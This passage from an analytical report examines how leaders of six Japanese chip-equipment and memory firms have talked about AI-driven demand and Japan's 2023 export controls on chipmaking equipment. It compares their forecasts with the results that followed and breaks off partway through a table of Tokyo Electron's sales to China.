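# Japanese chip-equipment and memory executives on AI demand and export controls

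## Who leads these companies, and what do the companies contribute to AI chips?

Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Lasertec, Screen and Disco are Japanese makers of chip equipment, the machines that factories use to make, inspect, test, cut and grind computer chips. A sixth Japanese company, Kioxia, makes flash memory, which stores data in phones and data centres. All six supply the artificial intelligence boom, because the servers that train and run AI models need many advanced processors and a lot of memory. The equipment makers also sell to chip factories in China, and since 23 July 2023 Japan has required a licence to export 23 types of chip equipment ("the 2023 rules"). The leaders of the six companies have talked about AI demand and export controls for years. How useful their remarks are depends partly on what each company sells and to whom.

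### From the mask to the server

An AI server holds several kinds of chip. Processors do the arithmetic, and stacks of memory chips beside each one, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), feed it data quickly. Drives full of NAND flash, which keeps its contents when the power is off, store the training data and the models. All of these chips start as patterns on a silicon wafer, a thin disc with room for dozens or hundreds of them.

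Lithography uses light to print those patterns from a master plate (the mask) onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light of a very short wavelength. ASML of the Netherlands is the world's only supplier of EUV lithography machines, and TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts its 2025 revenue at $27.5 billion. The Japanese companies Lasertec and Tokyo Electron sell other machines that an EUV production line needs.

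Lasertec develops systems that inspect the masks. A flaw on a mask reappears on every wafer printed from it, so missing one can ruin many expensive chips. In *President's Message*, Sendoda says Lasertec developed the world's first "actinic" inspection system for patterned EUV masks, meaning one that examines the mask with EUV light itself. This matters because an EUV mask is a mirror built from many thin layers, and some flaws beneath the surface show up only at the wavelength that will print the chip. Lasertec's main rival in mask inspection is the American company KLA, which has long sold machines that use longer wavelengths. Lasertec leaves most manufacturing to outside partners and keeps its own engineers on research and work with customers.

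Tokyo Electron makes coater/developers, which spread a light-sensitive film on the wafer before exposure and wash away the unwanted parts afterwards. They are by far its strongest product. The research firm ENVALITH, reporting on the company's April 2026 briefing, put its share of the world coater/developer market at 91% in 2025. In an older interview with The Worldfolio, the chief executive, Toshiki Kawai, claimed a share of about 90% overall and 100% for EUV mass production.

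The film is only a stencil. To build the circuit, the factory repeatedly etches the wafer (removes material in the pattern) and deposits thin films of new material on top. Tokyo Electron sells machines for both steps, but its share of these markets is much smaller. In 2025 it had 23% of the market for dry etching, which uses gases rather than liquids, according to ENVALITH. Its competitors there include the American companies Lam Research and Applied Materials. Morningstar's *Tokyo Electron Ltd* puts its share of all wafer fabrication equipment at 10%, the fourth largest. Claims about Tokyo Electron's market share therefore mean little unless they specify the type of machine.

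The company also expects newer chip designs to help its etching and deposition business. TrendForce reported that Hiromitsu Kambara, the head of its subsidiary Tokyo Electron Miyagi, argued that as designers stack more layers vertically, each wafer needs more rounds of deposition and etching, so the factory needs more machines. This reasoning is sound for the number of machines per wafer, but the number of wafers still depends on demand for chips.

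Screen leads the market for machines that clean wafers between these steps. On an earnings call in May 2025, transcribed as *Q4 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), its management quoted market shares from the research firm Gartner: 42% for machines that clean one wafer at a time, 46% for those that clean wafers in batches and 45% for spin scrubbers, which brush the surface. Morningstar's *Screen Holdings Co Ltd* gives a lower figure, 35% of all wet cleaning in 2025. Since all three Gartner figures are above 35%, Morningstar must be counting a wider set of machines or a year when Screen's share was lower.

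Either way, Screen is the largest supplier. Its oldest serious rival is Tokyo Electron, another company in this group. Tokyo Electron entered the cleaning business and began taking share in 1993, according to The Shashi's *SCREEN Holdings*. Screen had 48% of the batch cleaning market and 33% of the single-wafer cleaning market in 2022, according to the same history. Compared with the Gartner figures, those shares suggest that the gains since then have come in single-wafer machines, although the two sources may not measure the market in the same way.

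Once the circuits are finished, Disco's machines grind the wafer thin from the back, polish it and cut it into separate chips. HBM has made this work more valuable because each memory chip in a stack has to be very thin, and a crack in one can spoil the whole stack. Disco also sells the blades and grinding wheels that its machines wear out. Disco's *Top Message*, the president's letter to shareholders of June 2026, links sales of these consumables to how heavily customers use their equipment, so the sales are a rough gauge of factory activity. The letter doesn't include market share figures, but Disco is the leading company in cutting and grinding. Its closest competitor is Tokyo Seimitsu, also Japanese.

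Advantest's testers check the chips on the wafer before cutting, so that the factory doesn't package defective ones, and again after packaging. Early testing matters more for AI processors because a bad one may end up in a package with several good, expensive HBM stacks. Advantest's *Notice of Changes of Representative Directors* (2024) describes the company as "the leading manufacturer" of automatic test equipment for semiconductors, without giving a market share. Its main rival is Teradyne of the United States. Advantest also has a small presence at the start of the process, making electron microscopes for mask production.

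Unlike the other companies here, Kioxia buys chip equipment and sells chips. Its NAND flash competes with that of Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron and Sandisk of the United States, and it does not make HBM. In Kioxia's *Press Conference for the Change in President and Chief Executive Officer* (2026), Hiroo Ota, then about to become chief executive, set out the company's view that its market has had three phases. In the 2000s NAND went into memory cards, and customers mostly wanted capacity. In the 2010s it moved into smartphones, PCs and servers, and reliability mattered as much as capacity. The third phase is generative AI, where both training and inference (running a finished model) process so much data that drives also need to be fast and use little power.

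Ota promised "disciplined" capital spending at Kioxia. *Kioxia keeps NAND capex in check as AI inference reshapes SSD demand* (Yu, 2026) reported in June that the company was putting long-term supply agreements and the efficiency of its Japanese factories ahead of aggressive expansion. This restraint helps Kioxia by supporting memory prices, but it also means fewer orders for equipment makers.

### Why China matters more to some than to others

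Mature chips are made with older, coarser processes and go into cars, appliances and industrial machinery. Chinese factories have bought a lot of equipment to make them. A company that sells mostly to makers of the most advanced chips has little of this business, so it has less to lose if a government restricts trade with China.

Lasertec's EUV inspection machines are useful only to factories that print chips with EUV. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China, so Lasertec had hardly any Chinese sales of these inspection machines to lose.

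Screen is in nearly the opposite position, because every wafer needs cleaning, whether it is for AI processors or cheap washing-machine controllers. China supplied 42% of its group sales in the year to March 2025. Yoichi Kondo, then its finance chief, said on the May 2025 call that growth in chip equipment had come from advanced factories in Taiwan and mature-chip factories in China. Screen also has a lot to gain or lose from the AI boom. ENVALITH puts Screen's sales to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's AI processors, at ¥88.5 billion in the year to March 2026, or 14.6% of the total.

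Tokyo Electron resembles Screen in this respect. Its equipment covers steps from coating to cleaning, and ENVALITH's *Tokyo Electron Limited* reports that 90.2% of its sales come from outside Japan. Advantest and Disco fall somewhere in between, because all chips need testing and cutting, but advanced chips need more of both.

The 2023 export controls mostly exclude equipment for mature chips, so a company could earn two-fifths of its revenue in China and have few of those sales blocked. It would still be exposed if governments tightened the rules or Chinese customers switched to Chinese suppliers. Kioxia may even benefit from the controls, because they restrict equipment that its Chinese competitors need to make NAND.

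### Who speaks for the companies

Four of the six companies have changed chief executives since the 2023 rules took effect, so a company's remarks from summer 2023 and from 2026 often come from different people.

| Company | Chief executive in July 2023 | Present chief executive | In post since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | Toshiki Kawai | Toshiki Kawai | January 2016 |
| Advantest | Yoshiaki Yoshida | Doug Lefever | April 2024 |
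| Lasertec | Osamu Okabayashi | Tetsuya Sendoda | July 2024 |
| Screen | Toshio Hiroe | Masato Goto | June 2025 |
| Disco | Kazuma Sekiya | Kazuma Sekiya | before 2023 |
| Kioxia | Nobuo Hayasaka | Hiroo Ota | April 2026 |

Kawai had led Tokyo Electron for more than seven years when the 2023 rules took effect. His career there began in 1986 and included running one of its deposition businesses, according to the company's notice for its 2024 shareholders' meeting. Many of the company's public statements come from its finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, whom The Official Board's *Hiroshi Kawamoto* lists as senior vice president of the finance division. A headline that begins "Tokyo Electron says" may well be based on Kawamoto's words rather than Kawai's.

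Advantest's titles can also confuse readers, because it splits the roles of president and chief executive between two people, while most of the other companies give both to one. When Lefever became group chief executive, Koichi Tsukui became president and chief operating officer, and Yoshida moved to chair the board.

The newer leaders were all promoted from within, several of them from customer-facing roles. Sendoda joined Lasertec in 2008 and was its chief sales officer before becoming president. Lasertec's *Representative Director, Tetsuya Sendoda* lists both jobs as current, so the person who assesses Lasertec's market for investors also runs its sales. Ota (spelled Oota on some Kioxia pages) joined Toshiba, Kioxia's former parent, in 1985 and worked for three decades in memory-chip engineering and technical marketing. Hayasaka had led Kioxia since January 2020, through a severe slump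 in memory prices and a stock market listing in December 2024. A list of officers from Kioxia (2026) also names Stacy Smith as executive chairman and Yoshihiko Kawamura as finance chief.

Hiroe became chairman of Screen in June 2025 after serving as president since 2019, according to GlobalData's *Screen Holdings Co Ltd*. Goto succeeded Hiroe and is listed as president in Screen Holdings' *投資単位の引下げに関する考え方及び方針等について* (2026), a stock exchange filing of 25 June 2026 about the minimum size of a share purchase.

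### What kind of evidence their statements are

Most of these executives' public statements come from quarterly earnings calls, press interviews and letters to shareholders. The calls tend to be the most informative because analysts ask questions that the company did not choose. During Screen's May 2025 call, a Morgan Stanley MUFG analyst asked how far ahead management could see. Hiroe answered that the company could see the first half of its fiscal year and about half of the following quarter, and that projects beyond the end of the year were still uncertain. That is roughly six months of visibility, which is useful context when an equipment maker talks about demand several years out.

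Executives aren't questioned about what they write in shareholder letters, but the letters aren't purely promotional. In a June 2026 letter, Sekiya reports record sales and a sixth straight year of record profit, but also concedes that it is difficult to predict when new technologies will reach the market.

Transcripts need care because they sometimes name the wrong speaker. *Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), which covers Screen's July 2025 call, puts all of Goto's remarks under Hiroe's name, even where the speaker says "Goto will answer". The transcript of the May call puts Hiroe's farewell to investors under Kondo's name. Lasertec's website has a similar but smaller problem, with Okabayashi's name at the top of a president's message that Sendoda signed.

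Forecasts from the industry's trade body are not fully independent of the companies. Kawai chairs the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ), and its *Directors As of May 15, 2025* (2025) lists Advantest's Yoshida as a vice chairman. SEAJ's *Market Forecast Report Semiconductor and FPD Manufacturing Equipment* (2026) says the association bases its outlook on demand forecasts from its own statistics subcommittees and market research by the 20 companies represented among its directors and auditors. When Kawai and the association agree that demand will grow, their agreement therefore adds little independent evidence.

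Leaders of listed companies also have commercial reasons to sound confident. Their audience includes shareholders, lenders, potential recruits, and customers deciding whether to order before a rival does. Share prices now depend heavily on AI. *Kioxia surpasses Toyota, eyes M&A push in face of AI boom* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Kioxia had overtaken Toyota as Japan's most valuable company by mid-June 2026. A pessimistic comment from Kioxia's chief executive could now cost shareholders a great deal of money.

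Company forecasts can also be too low, because executives would rather beat a forecast than explain why they missed it. Hiroe told investors in May 2025 that Screen's targets for the year to March 2026 were conservative because they allowed for American tariffs, while describing investment in advanced chips and in China's mature-chip factories as steady.

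## What do the executives say about AI demand, and have their forecasts held?

On 30 October 2026 Tokyo Electron forecast that its operating profit for the year to March 2027 would rise 87% to ¥1.17 trillion, more than analysts had expected. Hiroshi Kawamoto, the finance chief, told reporters that customers' interest was very strong and that "at present, there are no signs that this is slowing down" (Reuters, *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns*, 2026).

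Investors were less sure. Shares in Alphabet, Intel and Amazon had fallen overnight on doubts that their heavy capital spending would pay off, and Tokyo Electron's shares closed 5% lower before the results came out. In Reuters' *Asia chip firms see strong AI demand; market jitters continue* (2026), David Gibson of MST Financial blamed doubts about AI financing, the wider adoption of AI and the stock market listing of the AI company Anthropic.

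Kawamoto and the investors may both be right, because they were talking about different periods. Kawamoto described what chipmakers want to buy now, while the investors were asking whether the technology companies that buy the chips will earn enough from AI to still be buying them in a few years.

### Why the equipment makers gain

Two days earlier, Advantest had raised its forecast for the second time in six months. It now expects sales of ¥1.863 trillion and operating profit of ¥967 billion, up 94% from the year before, in the year to March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *アドバンテスト、通期予想を再び上方修正 売上高1兆8630億円に 中間期は過去最高* (2026). In the first half of that year, sales rose 60.5% to ¥845.2 billion and operating profit nearly doubled to ¥456.8 billion. Advantest's *Consolidated Financial Results of FY2026 Q2 (Semi-Annual)* (2026) attributes the demand to customers making more AI chips and to the chips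 getting more complex.

More complex chips take longer to test, and if each chip takes twice as long, a factory needs twice as many testers for the same output. Advantest's *Q1 FY2026 (Three months ended June 30th, 2026) Financial Briefing Q&A Summary* (2026) describes longer test times and additional rounds of testing, especially for AI accelerators (the processors that do most of the calculation), whose makers increasingly stack several pieces of silicon in one package. Growth in the number of chips comes mainly from inference and from the general-purpose processors that work alongside the accelerators. Advantest is planning for much more testing. It built about 1,000 processor testers in 2020 and had aimed to be able to build 10,000 a year by around the end of 2028. It is now trying to get there sooner, and said the next step could be 15,000 or more.

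The weak yen inflated these results. The dollar averaged 160 yen in the half-year, up from 146 a year earlier, and Advantest makes 99.4% of its sales abroad. If all those sales were in dollars, growth without the currency effect would have been about 46%, which is still very fast but a better guide to demand than 60.5%.

The new forecast also implies that Advantest's quarterly operating profit will fall slightly. Subtracting the first half from the full year leaves about ¥510 billion for October to March, or ¥255 billion a quarter, compared with about ¥267 billion in July to September. This is partly because the company assumes a stronger yen, at 150 to the dollar, and partly because of memory chip prices. Advantest's testers contain many memory chips, so the memory shortage raises its costs as well as its sales.

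Disco gains as HBM stacks get taller, because each extra memory chip means more grinding per AI processor. The record profit in Kazuma Sekiya's June 2026 letter is consistent with this, although Disco also sells equipment for many other kinds of chip.

Lasertec benefits because finer patterns make smaller flaws harmful, and because the most advanced chips need more EUV masks. But a chipmaker can print many wafers from one set of masks, so Lasertec's orders should depend more on how many new designs and production lines its customers start than on how many AI chips they sell. Its orders could level off while chip output is still rising. Demand for Screen's cleaning machines follows production volume more closely. Each added layer needs cleaning, and smaller particles can ruin a chip when its circuits are finer.

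### Kioxia's profits come mostly from higher prices

AI systems need NAND flash for more than storing training data. A model working through a long document or task builds up intermediate results, and it runs faster if it can keep them instead of recalculating them. HBM is too small and expensive to hold them all, so some can go onto fast drives. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, increase the amount of data to store. Kioxia is developing drives meant to reduce the need for HBM, according to 卜's article *铠侠Q3营业利润环比飙升57%，资本开支大幅不及预期，Q4利润指引也低于预期* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

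Kioxia's chief executive, Hiroo Ota, said in July 2026 that AI use "has been expanding rapidly" and that the company had "high expectations" for continued growth in the flash memory market. He was speaking at Kioxia's new factory in Kitakami, in northern Japan, according to AFP's *AI ignites 'ignored sector' for Japan chipmaker Kioxia* (2026). Kioxia was planning a US share listing at the time, which gave him a reason to sound optimistic. A local bar owner told AFP that locals were "anxious about how long it will last."

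Kioxia's operating profit nearly doubled to ¥870 billion in the year to March 2026, according to StorageNewsletter's *Kioxia* (2026). Its net profit for April to June 2026 was more than 45 times that of a year earlier, according to AFP's *Chipmaker Kioxia reports AI-driven 45-fold surge in quarterly net profit* (2026). In July to September, it made an operating profit of ¥1.995 trillion on sales of ¥2.48 trillion, more than twice its operating profit for the whole year to March.

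Kioxia's sales grew in April to June mostly because prices rose. Its average selling price was up roughly 70% from the previous quarter, while the amount of memory it shipped, measured in bits, grew by a low single-digit percentage, TrendForce reported. Analysts expected the same pattern for the year to March 2027. Their average forecasts, collected by S&P Global (2026) in July, were for prices to rise 255%, shipments 19% and sales 319%.

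Kioxia's sales of memory for phones and other devices rose by about half between April–June and July–September, to ¥788.9 billion. Yet the company expects demand from phones and personal computers to remain sluggish, according to Jiji Press's *Kioxia Holdings' April-Dec. Net Profit Projected to Surge 24-Fold* (2026). Sales most likely rose because of higher prices, as data centres are buying so much NAND that phone makers have to pay more too.

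Price rises are very profitable because the chips cost about the same to make as before. For the same reason, price falls cut profit sharply. Kioxia's costs in July to September were about ¥485 billion. If prices halved while costs and shipments stayed the same, operating profit would fall by 62%.

That sensitivity helps explain the reaction to Kioxia's results on 30 October. The company forecast operating profit of about ¥2 trillion for October to December, almost the same as in the previous quarter and below the ¥2.35 trillion that analysts had expected. Its shares had already fallen about 60% from their June peak, and 이데일리's *日 키옥시아, 15% 폭락…AI 메모리 성장 '제자리' 쇼크* (2026) reported that they fell another 15% during trading on 2 November.

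Kioxia's management blamed the exchange rate for the flat outlook and said data-centre demand should stay strong. The exchange rate can explain only a small part of the shortfall against analysts' forecasts. Kioxia assumed 157 yen to the dollar, down from 161 in the previous quarter. Even if all its sales were in dollars and all its costs in yen, that change would cut profit by only about ¥62 billion, and the company's forecast was ¥355 billion below the analysts'. Slower price rises are a more plausible reason. Hsiao (2026), in *Kioxia's AI storage boom faces a test as pricing gains moderate*, asks whether shipments to data centres can keep sales growing as the price surge fades.

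### Restraint and a $31 billion plan

Kioxia was prioritizing newer generations of its NAND in June 2026 as part of its restraint on new capacity, Yu reported. Newer generations store more data on each wafer, so a company can ship more memory without building another factory. Two months later, Kioxia and its American manufacturing partner Sandisk proposed investing ¥5 trillion ($31 billion) in Japan through 2032. Tjaardstra (2026) reported in *Kioxia and Sandisk to invest $31bn in Japan for AI buildout* that the plan depends on government support.

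These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Over six years, ¥5 trillion comes to about ¥208 billion a quarter, or ¥104 billion each if the partners split the cost equally. Kioxia's capital spending in July to September was ¥84.6 billion, below both that figure and the ¥101.3 billion that analysts had expected, so the plan would mean a moderate increase. Kioxia has so far sent much more of the windfall to shareholders than to factories. In August it spent ¥800.3 billion buying back its own shares, more than nine times its capital spending for the quarter.

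This caution is justified because memory makers have repeatedly built too much capacity in good years, and prices have then collapsed. To reduce that risk, Kioxia has signed multi-year contracts with Meta, Amazon and other large data-centre operators. It wants sales agreed in advance with such customers to make up half of the memory it ships by 2028. Such contracts make future shipments more certain, but they protect profits only if they also fix the price.

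### Warnings from Lefever and Kawai

Advantest's chief executive, Doug Lefever, gave the clearest warning about the AI boom, when it was much smaller. According to Tsai and Li in *TEL CEO*, Lefever told the Financial Times around the turn of 2025 that a slowdown in AI investment by American companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft could disrupt the chip supply chain. He also said that demand for phones with AI features was still limited, though new applications could make it surge and offset declines elsewhere.

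Lefever described what would happen if a slowdown came, and none has come yet, so that claim is untested. Advantest now has more to lose, because its operating profit for one half-year is close to its total for the whole previous year. A slowdown could start with investors. On 30 October they marked down Alphabet and Amazon while both companies were still spending heavily, and if that continues, the companies' managers will come under pressure to spend less.

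Toshiki Kawai of Tokyo Electron has worried more about companies investing too little. Japanese chipmakers had half of the world market in the 1980s and now have about a tenth. Explaining this decline to the Korea Economic Daily in September 2024, Kawai said, "As the economy turned bad, Japanese chipmakers slashed their investments," while foreign rivals, including Korean ones, kept investing aggressively (Kim 2024, *Tokyo Electron*). He presented Tokyo Electron as a company that had learned the lesson, with plans to spend more than ¥1.5 trillion on research and development over five years and to hire 10,000 people.

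Kawai's argument has some merit, because a chip factory takes years to plan and build, so a company that stops investing in a slump has too little to sell in the next upturn. But some companies outside Korea also invested through downturns and went bankrupt, and they are easier to forget than the Korean companies that survived. Kawai also sells the machines, and would benefit if customers kept buying them in bad years. Kioxia's restraint doesn't contradict Kawai's advice, because Kioxia is holding back in a boom. Its spending when prices fall will show whether it follows that advice.

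Asked in that interview whether Japan's chip industry could recover, Kawai said that governments around the world were becoming more active in supporting the industry, then pointed to Japan's universities and its strong suppliers of equipment and materials. He did not treat state support as a problem.

### How the forecasts compare with the results

Since mid-2025, Tokyo Electron and Advantest have mostly been too pessimistic. The table compares their operating profit forecasts with what followed. Advantest's forecasts for the year to March 2026 come from FilingReader's *Advantest raises full-year forecast, interim dividend on strong AI demand* (2025) and Japan IR. Tokyo Electron's July 2025 forecast is its expected sales multiplied by its expected profit margin, and its result is calculated from the 87% rise it forecast in October 2026.

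| Company | Accounting year | Forecast made in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | to March 2026 | July 2025 (a cut) | about ¥571 billion | about ¥626 billion (10% higher) |
| Advantest | to March 2026 | October 2025 | ¥374 billion | ¥499.1 billion (33% higher) |
| Advantest | to March 2026 | January 2026 | ¥454 billion | ¥499.1 billion (10% higher) |
| Advantest | to March 2027 | April 2026 | ¥627.5 billion | ¥456.8 billion in the first half |
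| Advantest | to March 2027 | July 2026 | ¥846 billion | as above |
| Advantest | to March 2027 | October 2026 | ¥967 billion | as above |
| Tokyo Electron | to March 2027 | October 2026 | ¥1.17 trillion | due in spring 2027 |

On Tokyo Electron's earnings call in July 2025, Kawai cut the forecast for the year to March 2026 to sales of ¥2.35 trillion and an operating margin of 24.3%. The forecast for April to September stayed the same, so the whole cut fell on the following six months. Kawai's view of demand for chips hadn't changed, but Kawai said customers now wanted to get more good chips out of the equipment they already had, keep supply in line with demand to protect their profits, and move from "proactive to solid investment". As a result, Kawai expected the world market for wafer-processing equipment to shrink by 5% over the accounting year.

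Within nine months Tokyo Electron had earned about 10% more than the reduced forecast. This suggests that its forecasts follow what customers tell it, and that customers can change their plans quickly in either direction. In January 2025, when the company hoped AI would make up for falling sales in China, Kawamoto had projected that AI-related sales would exceed ¥1 trillion in the year to March 2026 and make up 40% of total sales. After the forecast was cut, 40% of total sales would have been only ¥940 billion, less than the ¥1 trillion projected.

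Advantest's errors are larger, and all of them are underestimates. Its January 2026 forecast was ¥45 billion too low, even though only about two months of the accounting year were left. Advantest (2026) put this down to continued strong demand for AI-related applications between January and March. The company's sales for July to September 2025 were also higher than it forecast, at ¥262.9 billion against ¥237.2 billion, according to Investing.com's *Advantest raises FY26 guidance after strong Q2 results* (2025).

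The low forecasts are probably due in part to deliberate caution, but that can't be the whole explanation, because outside analysts, who gain nothing from aiming low, also forecast too little growth. In July 2026, Advantest said it expected profit to grow by 70%, while analysts had expected 42% on average (Chiang, 2026, *Advantest lifts fiscal 2026 forecast as AI chip test demand surges*). Advantest said in its briefing notes that month that demand from inference chips, general-purpose processors and working memory was growing faster than it had expected in April.

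Kioxia's short-term forecasts have been closer. In July 2026 it forecast a net profit of ¥2.112 trillion for April to September, according to Jiji Press' *Kioxia Expects 36-Fold Profit Surge on AI Demand* (2026). It made ¥2.198 trillion, 4% more. The forecast was easier to make because the half-year was already two-thirds over.

One of Kawai's longer-range targets has also held up well so far. In the September 2024 interview, he aimed for annual sales above ¥3 trillion by 2027 with an operating margin above 35%, which implies a profit of at least ¥1.05 trillion. That profit looked out of reach after the July 2025 cut, but the latest forecast of ¥1.17 trillion exceeds it. Whether the margin reaches 35% also depends on sales.

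### How far ahead the companies can see

An equipment maker's forecast for the next six months is largely the sum of what its customers have ordered or say they will order. When such forecasts prove right or too low, they are good evidence that the orders are real, and they show that the executives weren't inventing demand to support the share price.

The executives' forecasts are weak evidence about demand in 2028 or 2030. Advantest says its customers used to share little more than six months of plans and now discuss 18 months with it, because factories and packaging plants are short of capacity and suppliers need time to expand. Plans shared in July 2026 would therefore reach only to January 2028, and a customer can revise a plan more easily than it can cancel a contract. Shortages can also make demand look stronger than it is, since customers who fear missing out order early. In its January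 2026 briefing notes, Advantest acknowledged that early purchases helped produce a record quarter at the end of 2025. Sales kept growing afterwards, so this did little harm, but early ordering near a peak would make the following fall steeper.

Tokyo Electron, Advantest and Kioxia all depend, directly or through chipmakers, on data-centre spending by the same few American technology companies, so their accurate forecasts are not independent confirmations. If those companies cut back, as Lefever warned, all three firms' forecasts could fail at the same time.

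The memory market may provide the first clear test of the executives' forecasts. Kioxia expects demand for NAND to keep exceeding supply throughout 2027, but TrendForce expects supply to loosen and prices to come under pressure in the second half of that year, as new factories open and demand for consumer electronics stays weak.

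## How did the executives respond to the 2023 export rules, and what happened next?

AI orders were still small when Japan's new export rules took effect in July 2023. Hiroshi Kawamoto, Tokyo Electron's finance chief, said the next month that the company was getting many AI-related inquiries but "the amount may at first be small", the Taipei Times reported. Memory makers were cutting back, and TSMC had just lowered its sales outlook. Tokyo Electron's sales were growing only in China, where the rules were likely to matter most.

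### From Washington's limits to Japan's

In October 2022 the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips and chip equipment without a licence. It also restricted the help American citizens could give certain Chinese factories, as Toh and Ogura reported in *Japan joins the US and Europe in chipmaking curbs on China*. The limits applied to factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (a smaller number means a finer process), NAND flash with 128 or more layers, and working memory at 18 nanometres or below.

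Chinese factories could have bought this equipment from Tokyo Electron in Japan or ASML in the Netherlands instead of from American companies. Washington asked both countries to introduce similar restrictions, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023). Japan announced its plan on 31 March 2023 and took public comments until 29 April. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which issues export licences, published the final rules in three documents on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July.

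The minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023) that the measure was "not intended to keep step with" the American one and that Japan had no particular country in mind. Few observers believed him, and in May Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that Japan had fallen into step with the United States, under a headline that described the rules as aimed at exports to China.

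Nishimura was right that the two sets of controls differed. Japan had accepted Washington's aim but written its own list. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, compared the two in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023). One of the 11 types of deposition equipment on Japan's list covered more than 95% of the deposition equipment on the American list. The other ten were not on the American list.

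### What needs a licence

The 23 types fall into six groups.

| Kind of equipment | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | machines that build up tungsten films atom by atom |
| Lithography | 4 | coater/developers designed for EUV |
| Cleaning | 3 | machines that change a wafer's surface before removing impurities |
| Etching | 3 | machines that cut very narrow, deep holes or trenches |
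| Heat treatment | 1 | machines that heat thin films to remove gaps |
| Inspection | 1 | machines that inspect EUV masks |

The lithography group includes EUV coater/developers, protective covers for EUV masks, and the equipment to make those covers. It also includes immersion lithography machines, which print through a film of water and which Nikon makes in Japan.

Technical thresholds keep many of the types narrow. One etching entry, for example, applies only to machines that can cut features less than 100 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, and it sets further conditions. A machine that etches wider, shallower features for a car chip doesn't meet the definition.

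The list covers kinds of equipment made by Tokyo Electron, Screen and Lasertec, but not Disco's cutting and grinding machines or Advantest's testers. Some early news reports said the rules covered "testing", but the only entry of that kind is EUV mask inspection. In April 2023 Chiang and Ke named Advantest among the affected suppliers in *Japanese semiconductor equipment makers worse hit by export controls than western peers*, probably because of this confusion.

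Exporters need a licence for every destination, but licences are much easier to get for some than for others. For 42 trusted territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, a company with good internal controls can get one licence that covers many shipments. These territories are Taiwan, Singapore and all members of the Wassenaar Arrangement (an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports) except Russia and Japan itself.

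The rules are stricter for about 160 other destinations, including China. Exporters generally need METI's approval for each sale, although Nakagawa and colleagues note that a company can apply for a licence covering repeated sales to one established customer. Selling without a licence is punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*.

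Nishimura said METI would approve sales as usual if it found no risk of military use. The written rules could therefore have blocked a lot of trade or very little. The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023) quoted Morningstar analyst Kazunori Ito saying that refusing every application could hurt Japan's equipment makers as well as China. METI doesn't publish details of how much trade it stops, so outsiders have to estimate this from sales and customs figures.

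### What each company said

Reuters' *Factbox-The Japanese chipmaking equipment manufacturers navigating export curbs* (2023), published on the day of the announcement, included company reactions but none from a named chief executive. A Tokyo Electron spokesperson made no specific commitment, saying the company would "respond appropriately after verifying the contents of the curbs".

Kawamoto, Tokyo Electron's finance chief, had been more forthcoming in February, after news that Japan would join the American effort but before Japan published any details. Kawamoto said China "will remain an important market" and that the company had no plans to shrink its operations there. "We do not just deal in cutting-edge equipment," Kawamoto added, according to the Taipei Times.

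Tokyo Electron had overestimated the damage from export controls before. In November 2022 it cut its sales forecast for the year to March 2023 by ¥250 billion, partly because of the American controls, and then raised it by ¥70 billion. Kawamoto said in February that the feared collapse in demand had not happened.

Screen said it would study the Japanese rules and ask METI for advice. When discussing the American limits earlier, it had said that higher demand elsewhere would probably make up for any fall in Chinese sales. At the time, it expected China to account for about ¥75 billion, or 20%, of its ¥375 billion in chip-equipment sales in the year to March 2023. Screen did not need other customers to replace those sales, because two years later China accounted for 42% of the whole group's sales.

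Lasertec expected "a limited, insignificant impact" because Chinese customers provided less than 10% of its sales, while Intel, Samsung and TSMC together provided more than 70%. This was the easiest forecast to make, since the only inspection machines on the list are for EUV masks, which Chinese factories had little use for.

Advantest had more at stake, because China had become its largest market in October to December 2022, with 32.9% of sales. An Advantest executive, whom Reuters did not name, said in January 2023 that there was "little risk" of the American limits directly preventing the company from selling testers. But the executive said the limits could affect sales indirectly, because a Chinese factory that couldn't get other companies' production equipment might change its plans and need fewer testers. When Japan announced its own rules, a spokesperson said only that Advantest would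 trade fairly and follow government policy.

The January remark is the most thoughtful of the responses because it accounts for how the machines in a chip factory depend on one another. A tester is useless without the equipment that makes the chips. The same reasoning applies to Disco, whose machines were also not on the list.

Disco and Kioxia do not appear to have commented publicly on the 2023 rules, but Kioxia's Lorenzo Flores, listed as executive vice chairman in 2023, discussed the American limits in autumn 2022. Vumetric's *Kioxia warns of potential cost of US chip policy over China* (2022) reports that Flores expected China to respond by investing more in its own NAND industry. He thought the limits might hold back the Chinese memory maker YMTC at first, but that faster Chinese development could later become a more serious threat to Kioxia. Of the companies covered here, only Kioxia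 had an executive who worried more about new competition than about losing customers.

Some outsiders expected more harm than the companies did. Chiang and Ke argued that Japanese equipment makers would suffer more than American and Dutch ones, because 39% of Japan's chip-equipment exports went to China in 2021, compared with 26% for the United States and 12.5% for the Netherlands. But the 39% included mature-chip equipment that the rules didn't cover, so the share at risk was smaller. Chiang and Ke also reported that suppliers complained the Japanese rules were more ambiguous than the American ones.

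Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies were more accurate. They expected the rules to have little extra effect on Tokyo Electron if they went no further than the American limits. CISTEC's comparison shows that the list went further in deposition, but Tokyo Electron's Chinese sales still grew.

### How much did sales to China grow?

Tokyo Electron's quarterly figures show the change most clearly. The yen amounts come from DIGITIMES and the percentages for those quarters follow from them.

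| Quarter | Total sales (¥ billion) | Sales to China (¥ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | 473.7 | 102.0 | 22% |
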